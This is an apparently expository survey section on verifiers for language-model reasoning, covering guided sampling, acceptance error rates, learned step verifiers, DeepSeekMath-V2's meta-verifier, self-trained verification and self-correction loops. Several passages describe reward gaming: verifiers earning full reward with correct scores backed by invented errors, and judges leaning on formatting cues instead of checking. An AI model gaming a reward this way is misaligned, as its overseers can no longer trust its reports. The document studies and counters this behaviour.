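They tested the method on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with three small generators. The main verifier was Qwen2.5 Math PRM 7B, and for one generator they also tried ReProbe, a verifier with about 20 million parameters. They trained Q by sampling ten continuations from each partial path. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best of four values of α for the guided method.

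| Generator | Verifier | Majority vote, 25 paths | Weighted vote, 25 paths | Guided, 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 7B | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7B | 54.2 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7B | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | ReProbe | 55.5 | 55.0 | 56.2 |

The gains over plain voting range from 0.7 to 9.1 points, though these figures are slightly inflated because the best α was chosen using the test results. The method also needs much more computation than a plain vote, about 6.5 times as much in the first row, because a 7-billion-parameter verifier processes everything that a much smaller generator produces. The weighted vote is the fairer comparison because it also uses a verifier. With Gemma, the guided method and the weighted vote are about level in accuracy and computation. With Qwen and the larger verifier, the guided method gains 3.7 points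 for about 15% more computation. With Llama, it gains eight points but uses about 2.4 times as much. With ReProbe, the guided method used less computation than the plain vote but gained little accuracy. All the generators are far weaker than current models.

The results depend heavily on how the system uses the scores. Fadeeva and colleagues also ran beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial paths at each step. With the same process verifier and the Qwen generator, it averaged 46.0%, below the 47.9% of a single unchecked attempt. Always taking the top score favours steps that the verifier overrates, whereas accepting each step with a probability proportional to its score sometimes lets lower-scoring steps through.

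No method of using the scores can make up for a verifier that misjudges the task. One question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. Two of the three sampled paths gave this answer, so the majority vote was correct. But the verifier scored those paths at 0.001 and 0.074, and gave 0.416 to a path that answered "no" because pink is a colour unrelated to either word. The weighted vote and the guided method both got the question wrong. The score of 0.001 was partly justified, because that path's reasoning concluded that the word would not be on the page, but its final answer was "yes".

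### The two error rates

When a verifier accepts or rejects a path outright, two numbers describe its reliability. The true acceptance rate a is the share of correct paths it accepts, and the false acceptance rate b is the share of wrong paths it accepts. The false rejection rate is 1 − a.

Suppose a share p of the generator's paths are correct. Then a share pa of all paths are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. The precision of a single accepted path is therefore

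precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a fraction p = 0.2 of the generated paths are correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction a = 0.9 of the correct paths and b = 0.1 of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 paths, 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 800 wrong paths. Precision is therefore 180 out of 260 accepted paths, or 69%, even though the verifier judges 90% of all paths correctly.

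In terms of odds, the formula becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × a / b.

An "accept" verdict multiplies the odds that a path is correct by a/b, which is 9 in this example. On a harder problem with p = 0.02, the same verifier has a precision of only 16%. Reaching 90% precision would require an a/b of 441, or a false acceptance rate of 0.2% if a stays at 0.9. On hard problems, lowering b matters much more than raising a, since a can only rise from 0.9 to 1. This explains the appeal of formal proof checkers, which bring b close to zero for proofs written in their language.

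Measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. At p = 0.2, its precision would be 38%. Another verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its precision would be 88%. It would accept about 14 of every 100 paths, compared with 44 for the first verifier, so the generator would have to produce more paths. The wrong solutions used to test AceMath-7B-RM were correct ones with artificial errors added, which may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

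Programs that models write to check work tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid work, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid work. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs blocked every attack designed to fool them but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

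Small tests can make a verifier look better than it is. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a step-by-step checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because a definition, read literally, allowed a case that experts normally exclude. Putting b = 0 into the formula gives a precision of 100%. But a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting ten invalid proofs in a row, and at p = 0.2 its precision would be 41%. (The work also calls accepting an invalid proof a "false negative", the reverse of the usual term, so error rates from different sources need care.)

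If the verifier returns a score, the designer balances a and b by choosing the acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets the threshold using only valid solutions. For example, to reject no more than 10% of correct solutions, one could score 50 known valid solutions and place the threshold so that at most five fall below it. This method doesn't require wrong solutions, but it controls only a, and b still has to be measured.

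The formula treats p, a and b as fixed, but verifiers are usually less accurate on the problems that generators solve least often. It also covers only a single accepted path, and repeated attempts give wrong paths more chances to pass.

### Making a weak generator reliable

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a learned step verifier can turn a weak generator into a reliable one. Suppose a generator produces a correct next step with probability α whenever all earlier steps are correct (this α is unrelated to the one in the guided method). The probability that a path of L steps is fully correct can then be as low as αᴸ. With α = 0.5 and ten steps, this is about one in a thousand.

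If a perfect verifier checks each step as the generator writes it, the system can discard a wrong step and ask for another. With up to 14 tries allowed per step, the chance of getting stuck anywhere in the ten steps is below 0.1%, and the system needs about 20 tries in total on average. Sampling whole paths until one is correct would take about 1,000 paths on average.

In practice the system has to learn the verifier. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

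- An expert can judge any step from the problem and the steps before it, and is available during training.
- The set of verifiers that the learning method considers contains one that always agrees with the expert.
- Training problems and new problems come from the same distribution.
- For at least a share γ of problems, the generator has a probability of at least α of continuing any correct partial path correctly. With several generators, only one of them needs to manage this at each step.

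The last assumption implies that every correct partial path can lead to a full solution, so the expert has to reject steps that are true but don't lead to one.

During training, the generator proposes steps, the current verifier accepts or rejects them, and the expert's labels correct the verifier when it makes a mistake. A second set of problems then serves to select one of the verifiers produced along the way. The finished system returns either a path or "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ over the training process, it satisfies

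- probability of returning a wrong path ≤ ε_s
- probability of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

Here ε_s and ε_c are the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates per problem. They divide a total error budget ε in proportion to M_s and M_c, the largest numbers of false acceptances and false rejections the learning method can make during training. Only false acceptances lead to wrong answers, while false rejections mostly lead to "I don't know".

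For example, let M_s = 1, M_c = 99, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01. The system would then return a wrong path on at most 0.05% of problems and "I don't know" on at most 16%, so more than 99.9% of the paths it returned would be correct. But the first training stage in the proof would use about 16,000 problems. With ten steps per path and α = 0.5, each problem could require up to 140 judgements from the expert, for a total of over two million. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are known, a program can look up the judgements instead of the expert making them.

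Requiring a verifier never to accept a wrong step can make learning far slower. Balcan and colleagues give a case with n possible verifiers, each of which rejects exactly one path. A learner that must never accept the wrong path has to reject every path it hasn't yet seen labeled, and can make n − 1 false rejections. A learner allowed one false acceptance can accept every path until it accepts the wrong one, and that mistake identifies the right verifier.

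Their lower bound applies to a less resource-intensive way to train, in which the verifier learns only from records of the generator working with a perfect verifier. They construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so this wrong step almost never appears in the records. After training on m records, any such verifier must either reject correct steps at a constant rate, however large m is, or have a false acceptance rate of at least a constant times d/m, where d measures how varied the set of possible verifiers is. Training on the verifier's own interactions lowers the false acceptance rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a false rejection rate of about d/m.

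This proof uses an artificial generator, so it shows that such records can be inadequate, not that they usually are. But a real generator's next attempt also depends on the rejections in its context, so a verifier trained only on another verifier's records might have to judge paths that its training didn't cover.

Real systems will rarely meet all of the theorem's conditions in full. Experts disagree, nobody can confirm that a set of neural networks contains a perfect verifier, and Balcan and colleagues note that their algorithms may be too slow to run. On research problems, the condition on the generator may be the hardest to meet. If a solution depends on an idea that the generator never proposes, α is zero at that step, and even a perfect verifier can only reject the steps the generator does propose.

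## The verifier as source of feedback: learning to locate errors

A verdict on each path is enough to choose among them, but not to revise one. In the coat problem, path B takes 20% of the wrong price. If the verifier only rejects path B, its verdict is correct, but the corrector still has to find the error. Wrong feedback can do more harm than none. If the verifier rejected path B on the grounds that 25% of 80 is not 20, its verdict would still be correct, but a corrector that followed the feedback would change a correct step and keep the faulty one.

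### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training a verifier on labels of right and wrong does not rule this out, and Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show why with a short formula. A generative verifier reads an input x, writes reasons r and gives a verdict v. If training rewards only the correct verdict v*, the average reward on that input is

Σᵣ P(r, v* | x) = P(v* | x).

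Summing over all the reasons the verifier could write leaves only the probability of the correct verdict. Two verifiers with the same accuracy therefore receive the same reward, even if one finds real errors and the other invents them. Sun and colleagues derive this for judges that choose the better of two answers, but it also applies to verifiers that accept or reject a path.

Training a verifier on verdicts alone might still improve its reasons, because finding the real error is a reliable way to reach the right verdict. Wen and colleagues made a similar argument for generators trained on final answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the opposite in judges that compare two answers to a request. They split human experts' reasons into separate points and measured the share of these points that a judge's own reasons matched. Training on verdicts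 alone lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21. The proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They argue that a reward for a two-way choice is only weakly tied to careful checking, so the model relies on easier cues such as formatting instead.

Models show a similar gap between verdicts and reasons when they judge proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 888 model-written, university-level proofs, and 11 models judged them. Kong and colleagues scored the models first on their verdicts alone, then on whether both their verdicts and their reasons agreed with the experts'. On invalid proofs, the second score was 12.3 points lower on average. The score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken, fell from 73.3 to 55.1 at its highest effort setting. Scores on valid proofs barely changed, since there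 is little to get wrong when explaining why a sound proof is valid.

The experts annotated each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, and they separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The first error in a model's proof is often only a slip in notation, and a corrector given only that error as feedback will fix it and leave the proof invalid.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for the feedback

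In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that grades the verifier's reasons as well as its verdicts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 problems from an online archive of mathematics competitions. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs:

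- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier receives a problem, a proof and these criteria, and writes an analysis that summarises any issues and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the score reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

For a proof the experts scored 0, the verifier earns a reward of 1 if it gives a score of 0, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 0 if it gives 1. Hedging with a score of 0.5 brings no advantage when the verifier is unsure whether a proof is sound or fatally flawed. If it estimates a 70% chance that the proof is sound and a 30% chance that it is fatally flawed, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns only 0.5. The score reward is multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

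Shao and colleagues point out the weakness of this first stage. On a flawed proof, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving the right score and citing issues that do not exist. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model on the ratings. This meta-verifier receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the cited issues are real and whether they justify the score, and returns a quality score, R_meta. Training of the main verifier then continued with the combined reward

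R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score of 0 that rests on an invented gap earns nothing if the meta-verifier catches the invention. If they were added, the correct score would still earn part of the reward. Wang and colleagues also multiply a reward for reasons by a reward for the verdict. When they rewarded reasons alone, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. DeepSeek's version may still reward incomplete analyses. An analysis that finds only one of two fatal errors cites a real issue that justifies a score of 0, so it could earn full marks while giving the corrector no information about the other error.

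On proofs held out from training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier assigned these scores and had also supplied part of the reward, so the rise shows that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Expert ratings of the same analyses would be stronger evidence that they improved, but Shao and colleagues report none.

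The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so the measured benefit was all in the feedback. Other researchers have found that rewarding reasons also improves verdicts. Sun and colleagues break a judge's reasons into separate claims and use a program to check whether the claims are supported, cover the important differences between the answers and justify the verdict. A claim scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on. They then train on pairs of judgments, including pairs in which both judgments reach the same correct verdict but one gives better reasons. Kong and colleagues trained a proof verifier with a meta-verifier that, unlike DeepSeek's, sees expert annotations of the proof. The table compares training on verdicts alone with training on verdicts and reasons.

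| Study | Task | Starting model | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | better of two answers | Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | better of two answers | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | better of two answers | Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | better of two answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | proofs | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 66.4 | 69.0 |

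The scores measure only the verdicts, and the studies calculate them differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The gain on proofs is the least certain because Kong and colleagues tested on just 94 proofs. Still, rewarding reasons produced higher scores in every comparison, and it did not make the verdicts worse in DeepSeek's case.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the meta-verification reward to verifiers of images. The reward worked best when the verifier marked an error with a box on the image instead of describing it in words, and when training used separate objectives for the verdict and the explanation. In a mathematical proof, a step number is a close but inexact counterpart to the box.

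### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and so do the labels for training the verifier. Shao and colleagues first helped their experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then noticed that the experts' remaining job, checking whether the cited issues were real, was the meta-verifier's job. It is also easier than finding issues from scratch, so the expected gap between checking and solving appears again one level up. Their automatic procedure labels a proof as follows:

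1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports an issue that survives step 2, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

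A made-up example shows why the procedure needs both models. Suppose that one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain subtle error. By the coverage formula, 16 analyses find it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. But suppose that each analysis of a sound proof also has a 5% chance of inventing an error. Sixteen analyses then raise at least one false alarm 56% of the time. If the meta-verifier confirms all the real errors and only a tenth of the invented ones, and k is 2, the outcomes are:

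| Proof | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the subtle error | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| sound | 0.3% | 7% | 92% |

These figures assume that the analyses succeed and fail independently. In practice, a model that misses a kind of error once will often miss it again. If all n analyses miss the error, the flawed proof receives the label 1, and training on that label teaches the verifier to accept more proofs like it. Running more analyses helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes finds.

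The automatic procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement. They also used the verifier's scores as the reward for training the proof generator.

### Self-trained verification: a teacher that sees the solution

DeepSeek's method needs experts to rate both proofs and analyses, at least at the start. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaces the experts with reference solutions. A model that cannot find the error in a path by itself can often find it by comparing the path with a reference solution. In the coat problem, a reference would show 20% of 100 where path B has 20% of 80, and the verifier would only have to notice the difference.

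The same model plays two parts. The teacher, V*, has the problem x, the path y and the reference solution y* in its context. The student, V_θ, has only the problem and the path. Training works like this:

1. The generator writes a path.
2. The student writes a verdict and feedback on it.
3. At each token of the student's text, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
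4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

Suppose the student's feedback on path B has reached the words "the error is in the". The student might give most of the probability to "first" and the teacher, with the reference in view, to "second". The update makes "second" more likely for a student that has never seen the reference. In symbols, training minimises

L_distil(θ) = average over (x, y) of D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) ),

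where the dot stands for the verdict and feedback, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Wu and Raghunathan add a second term for verdicts:

L(θ) = L_distil(θ) + λ L_RL(θ).

The RL term rewards the student when its verdict matches whether the path's final answer is correct, and λ sets the term's weight. When the loop runs on a new problem, the verifier works without a reference.

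This technique is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on text it wrote itself. The simpler alternative is to train the student to reproduce feedback the teacher wrote. Wu and Raghunathan found no gain from that. They think the student does poorly when writing its own feedback because one departure from the teacher's wording leads to text unlike anything in its training. They do not claim that this holds in general.

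#### Results in mathematics and science

For the main experiments, Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both generator and verifier. They estimated its pass@1 on problems from DAPO, a mathematics dataset, using 32 attempts per problem. The Hard split contains problems with a pass@1 above zero but below 0.2, and the Hardest split contains those the model never solved in those attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 2% has about an even chance of landing in Hardest, since 0.98³² is about 0.52. They trained on both splits together and removed test problems that closely resembled a training problem, leaving about 150 test problems per split. They ran 32 independent loops of up to 20 rounds on each test problem.

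Training the verifier raised pass@1 at the end of the loop from 20.6% to 27.4% on Hard. On Hardest, pass@1 reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, about double the rate with the untrained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 17.8% on Hard and 2.7% on Hardest without a verifier. Smaller verifiers also benefited from this training. On Hard, pass@1 reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 21.7% with a trained 1.7-billion-parameter one, slightly better than with the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier. Training the verifier still helped when the generator had already been trained with RL until it stopped improving.

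The gains were much larger in science. Wu and Raghunathan applied the same method and question split to SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
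| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Better error-finding may not fully explain the rise from 1.5% to 21.0%. The largest model did no better than the one with 32 billion parameters, so raw ability does not seem to be the main obstacle on these questions. The verifier was trained on reference solutions from the same benchmark, so it may have learned scientific facts or the kind of answer the benchmark requires, and included these in its feedback. Such feedback would still be useful in a loop, but less likely to help with other questions.

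In mathematics, training made the verifier's verdicts more reliable. When the two verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was about three to five times higher. Its feedback also improved, which Wu and Raghunathan confirmed by running the loop with true verdicts and changing only the feedback.

#### What the trained feedback looks like

Wu and Raghunathan give examples in which both verifiers judged the same solution. In one problem, a sequence starts 1, 2, …, 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The generator took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2020 terms, which rounds down to 1010. The untrained verifier accepted this, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. The k-th term actually has a weight proportional to k, because later terms stay in the averaging window longer,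 so the limit is (2 × 2020 + 1)/3 = 1347. The trained verifier's feedback does not explain this, but it directs the corrector to the error.

Another problem is to count the triples of whole numbers a, b, c from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The answer is 48, but one solution gave 54. The untrained verifier rejected the solution, then recalculated 54 and concluded that "the final answer is actually correct". That feedback identifies no error for a corrector to fix. The trained verifier found a real mistake, the assumption that all three sums must be odd for the product not to be divisible by 4. The sums can never all be odd, because they add up to 2(a + b + c), which is even. But the trained verifier's feedback also describes two even factors as "not both divisible by 2", which is impossible.

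The trained verifier can also invent errors. In a problem about a slow watch, a solution correctly worked out that the watch had advanced 140 hours. The verifier marked this figure as incorrect, then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. The solution's actual mistake, which the feedback only hinted at, was to apply the watch's daily loss to the time shown on the watch instead of the true time. Wu and Raghunathan selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. Their training also has no step like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks whether cited errors are real.

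#### How much comes from the reference solution?

Research on generators suggests some caution in crediting the reference for gains from this kind of training. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to match a teacher, which was a frozen copy of itself, with and without giving the teacher extra information. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher saw no reference, by 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. The solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a second model, a full reasoning trace added two points partway through training.

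The teacher could help without a reference because the two copies of the model ran in different modes. The student wrote its answers with thinking mode off, and the teacher scored them token by token with thinking mode on. If both had used the same mode and prompt, they would have started out identical, and the student would have had nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues' caution therefore applies to self-trained verification to the extent that its teacher and student differ in more than the reference. A control in which the teacher sees an unrelated solution would show whether the teacher's help depends on the content of the reference.

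The student may also learn habits that only make sense with the reference in view. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, calls this leakage and notes that a reference changes the teacher's behaviour at every token, even where the student was already right. Some of Wu and Raghunathan's examples look like mild cases. In one, the trained verifier's feedback on a geometry problem mentions a correct approach using coordinates and vectors but gives no details. A model might write this way if it had learned to refer to a solution it can no longer see.

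The same review cites an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that varied the extra information given to a generator's teacher. Giving the teacher a critique matched to the errors in the generator's own attempt beat giving it a reference solution by 5.27 points. Feedback that locates errors may therefore help train a generator as well as revise its reasoning paths.

### Comparing the two methods

Wu and Raghunathan also tested alternatives to their method on the mathematics problems. RL on verdicts alone helped only slightly, as one would expect from Sun and colleagues' formula. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier had little effect, but this may not count against DeepSeek's approach, because the test did not reproduce it closely. Wu and Raghunathan had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which was trained on expert ratings of analyses, so they used GPT-5.2, a general OpenAI model, instead. A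 substitute that accepts invented errors or rejects real ones would give a poor reward.

The size of the verifier may matter just as much. RL provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. If none of a small verifier's analyses of a difficult path locates the error, even an accurate meta-verifier gives them all the same low score. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the teacher provides a target at every token. DeepSeek started from a far larger model, whose analyses already scored 0.85 on average before the meta-verifier was added to training. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, was working on problems chosen because it could rarely or never solve them.

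The tasks also differ. The DAPO problems have final answers, so a path that disagrees with the reference answer is certainly wrong. But a valid proof can take a completely different route from the reference, and a teacher that works by comparison might flag the difference as an error. Wu and Raghunathan did not test their method on proofs. Kong and colleagues found that rewarding reasons improved results on proofs, using a meta-verifier that had access to expert annotations. Both this meta-verifier and the self-trained teacher have information that the verifier lacks, and that may matter more than whether the signal is a score or token probabilities.

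The reported results are not directly comparable either, because DeepSeek measured the quality of the analyses, while Wu and Raghunathan measured how often the loop ended with a correct answer. A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same proofs with each method and then running the same loop. For now, the evidence favours self-trained verification for small models on problems with known answers, but it does not show which method is better for large models and proofs.

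### Artificial and real errors as training data

Both methods train the verifier on paths that a generator wrote. An easier way to get flawed paths is to insert errors into correct ones, so the developer also knows exactly where each error is. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) measures how well a verifier trained this way performs on questions that require combining facts from several passages, such as which of two films had the older director. The verifier checks each step as the generator writes it. For a faulty step, it returns the type of error, a diagnosis and guidance on what to do next.

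Kwon and colleagues had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, write about 3,900 correct reasoning paths and insert errors to make 7,600 faulty examples. They trained a first verifier on these and found recurring failures when it was used, such as confusing similar names or mishandling number comparisons. They then had the larger model write feedback for 848 hard cases of these kinds and added the cases to the training set. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five generators and three benchmarks.

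| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| The generator checks its own steps | 75.2 |
| Trained on inserted errors only | 82.7 |
| Trained on inserted errors and hard cases | 85.6 |

Inserted errors account for about two thirds of the improvement over having no verifier, and the hard cases account for the rest, although they make up only about 7% of the training set. The hard cases helped most on the benchmark with the longest chains of reasoning, where they raised accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain also varied by generator, from 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The hard cases probably help because inserted errors follow the categories the developers thought of, while a generator's own errors are often more plausible.

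The experiment compares inserted errors with a mixture rather than with real errors alone, and the mixture is slightly larger. The extra examples probably don't explain the difference, because when Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 examples whose reasoning the passages did not fully support, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, almost as much as the hard cases had raised it. The result may not transfer directly to mathematics, where there is no passage to check each step against.

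SAFE also suggests that a verifier should learn to write guidance. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy was 77.9% when it received only the diagnosis of an error and 85.4% when it received only the guidance, the same as with both.

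## The corrector: turning feedback into a better path

The corrector works from the problem, the failed path and usually the verifier's feedback, but systems differ in how much history they add. Wu and Raghunathan give the corrector only the latest path and the feedback on it. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) keep all earlier drafts and feedback in the context so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

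### Patching, rewriting and starting again

A corrector can patch the faulty step, rewrite the path from the first error onward, or discard the path and start over. In the coat problem, the error in path B comes near the end, so patching it is almost the same as rewriting from there. In a twenty-step proof with an error in step four, a patch is enough only if the later steps still hold after the change.

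StepCo, described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), takes the first approach. It uses a process verifier to identify errors in a mathematical solution, then prompts the generator to correct those errors.

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) corrects the reasoning path while the model is still writing it. The generator writes one unit at a time, such as an equation or a sentence, and the verifier checks only the units in which the model was unsure of its tokens. If the verifier rejects a unit, the generator rewrites it with the feedback in its context. Gao and colleagues point out that a model told to try again often repeats its mistake, because the same token probabilities lead to the same output. Their program therefore also lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected unit, most strongly where the model was least sure. If the second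 version fails too, the system goes back to an earlier checkpoint, since the error may have started there. The method's weakness is that the verifier never checks mistakes the model makes confidently.

Starting over discards any correct steps, but it may be the only way out of a wrong approach. If the failed path is still in the corrector's context, the new attempt is not an independent sample and may return to the same idea.

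When feedback comes from several sources, the order in which the corrector applies it can matter. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a separate feedback module for each type of error. The corrector received most of the feedback in one batch, but it renamed badly named variables immediately, because later comments might otherwise refer to names that no longer existed. The small open models of the time often failed to follow the feedback at all.

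### The arithmetic of one round

A round of revision can break correct answers as well as fix wrong ones:

new accuracy = old accuracy − correct answers flagged and broken + wrong answers flagged and fixed.

Suppose the verifier flags 10% of correct answers and the corrector makes half of those wrong. Suppose the verifier also flags 70% of wrong answers and the corrector fixes a fifth of those. The table applies these rates to 100 problems.

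| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the round | 60 | 80 |
| Correct, flagged and broken | 60 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3 | 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Wrong, flagged and fixed | 40 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 5.6 | 20 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Correct after the round | 62.6 | 78.8 |

The same verifier and corrector raise the weaker generator's accuracy but lower the stronger one's, because the stronger generator produces more correct answers that the corrector can spoil and fewer wrong ones that it can fix.

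Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this with two rates. The harm rate H is the share of correct answers that a round breaks, here 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong answers it fixes, here 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If A is the accuracy before the round, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH.

The change is positive only when A is below R / (R + H), which is 73.7% in the example. A generator that is already right 95% of the time gains only if R is more than 19 times H.

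Two of Zhang's measurements show the effect clearly. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, both older open models, revised their own answers on different tests, and each fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its correct answers and still gained 25.5 points, because it started at only 17.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The larger one broke just 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. (The smaller model's starting score is surprisingly low for such easy problems, so some of its gain may come from a poor first prompt or a tight token limit.)

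What happens over many rounds depends on whether the loop stops at acceptance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, study the case where it does not, and the model reconsiders every answer in every round. If H and R stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

Aₜ = L − (1 − H − R)ᵗ (L − A₀), where L = R / (R + H).

The limit L does not depend on the starting accuracy. In the example, both generators' accuracy moves toward 73.7%, and after five rounds the weaker one rises to 68.9% and the stronger one falls to 75.9%. The formula closely matched five-round runs on the models and datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. If every verdict is correct, H is zero and the limit is 100%, provided the corrector has some chance of fixing every problem.

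The loop works better if it stops revising a path once the verifier accepts it. In the example, the verifier rejects 22 of the stronger generator's 100 paths in the first round. After revision, an average of 6.8 of these are correct and 15.2 are wrong. That is 31% correct, far below the break-even point, so a second round at the same rates raises overall accuracy from 78.8% to 80.6%. Assuming constant rates is optimistic, because paths that are still wrong after one revision are probably harder to fix.

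### The dispute over self-correction

Self-Refine argued early on that a model can improve its own work without outside help. One model acts as generator, verifier and corrector for up to four rounds, with no extra training. Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results depended on how specific the feedback was. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

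Most of these tasks concerned style or meeting a list of requirements. On mathematics, the gains were between zero and 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so the corrector had nothing to act on. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains exceeded five points.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested the claim directly on reasoning tasks. They asked a model to answer, review its answer and answer again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

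| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With true verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
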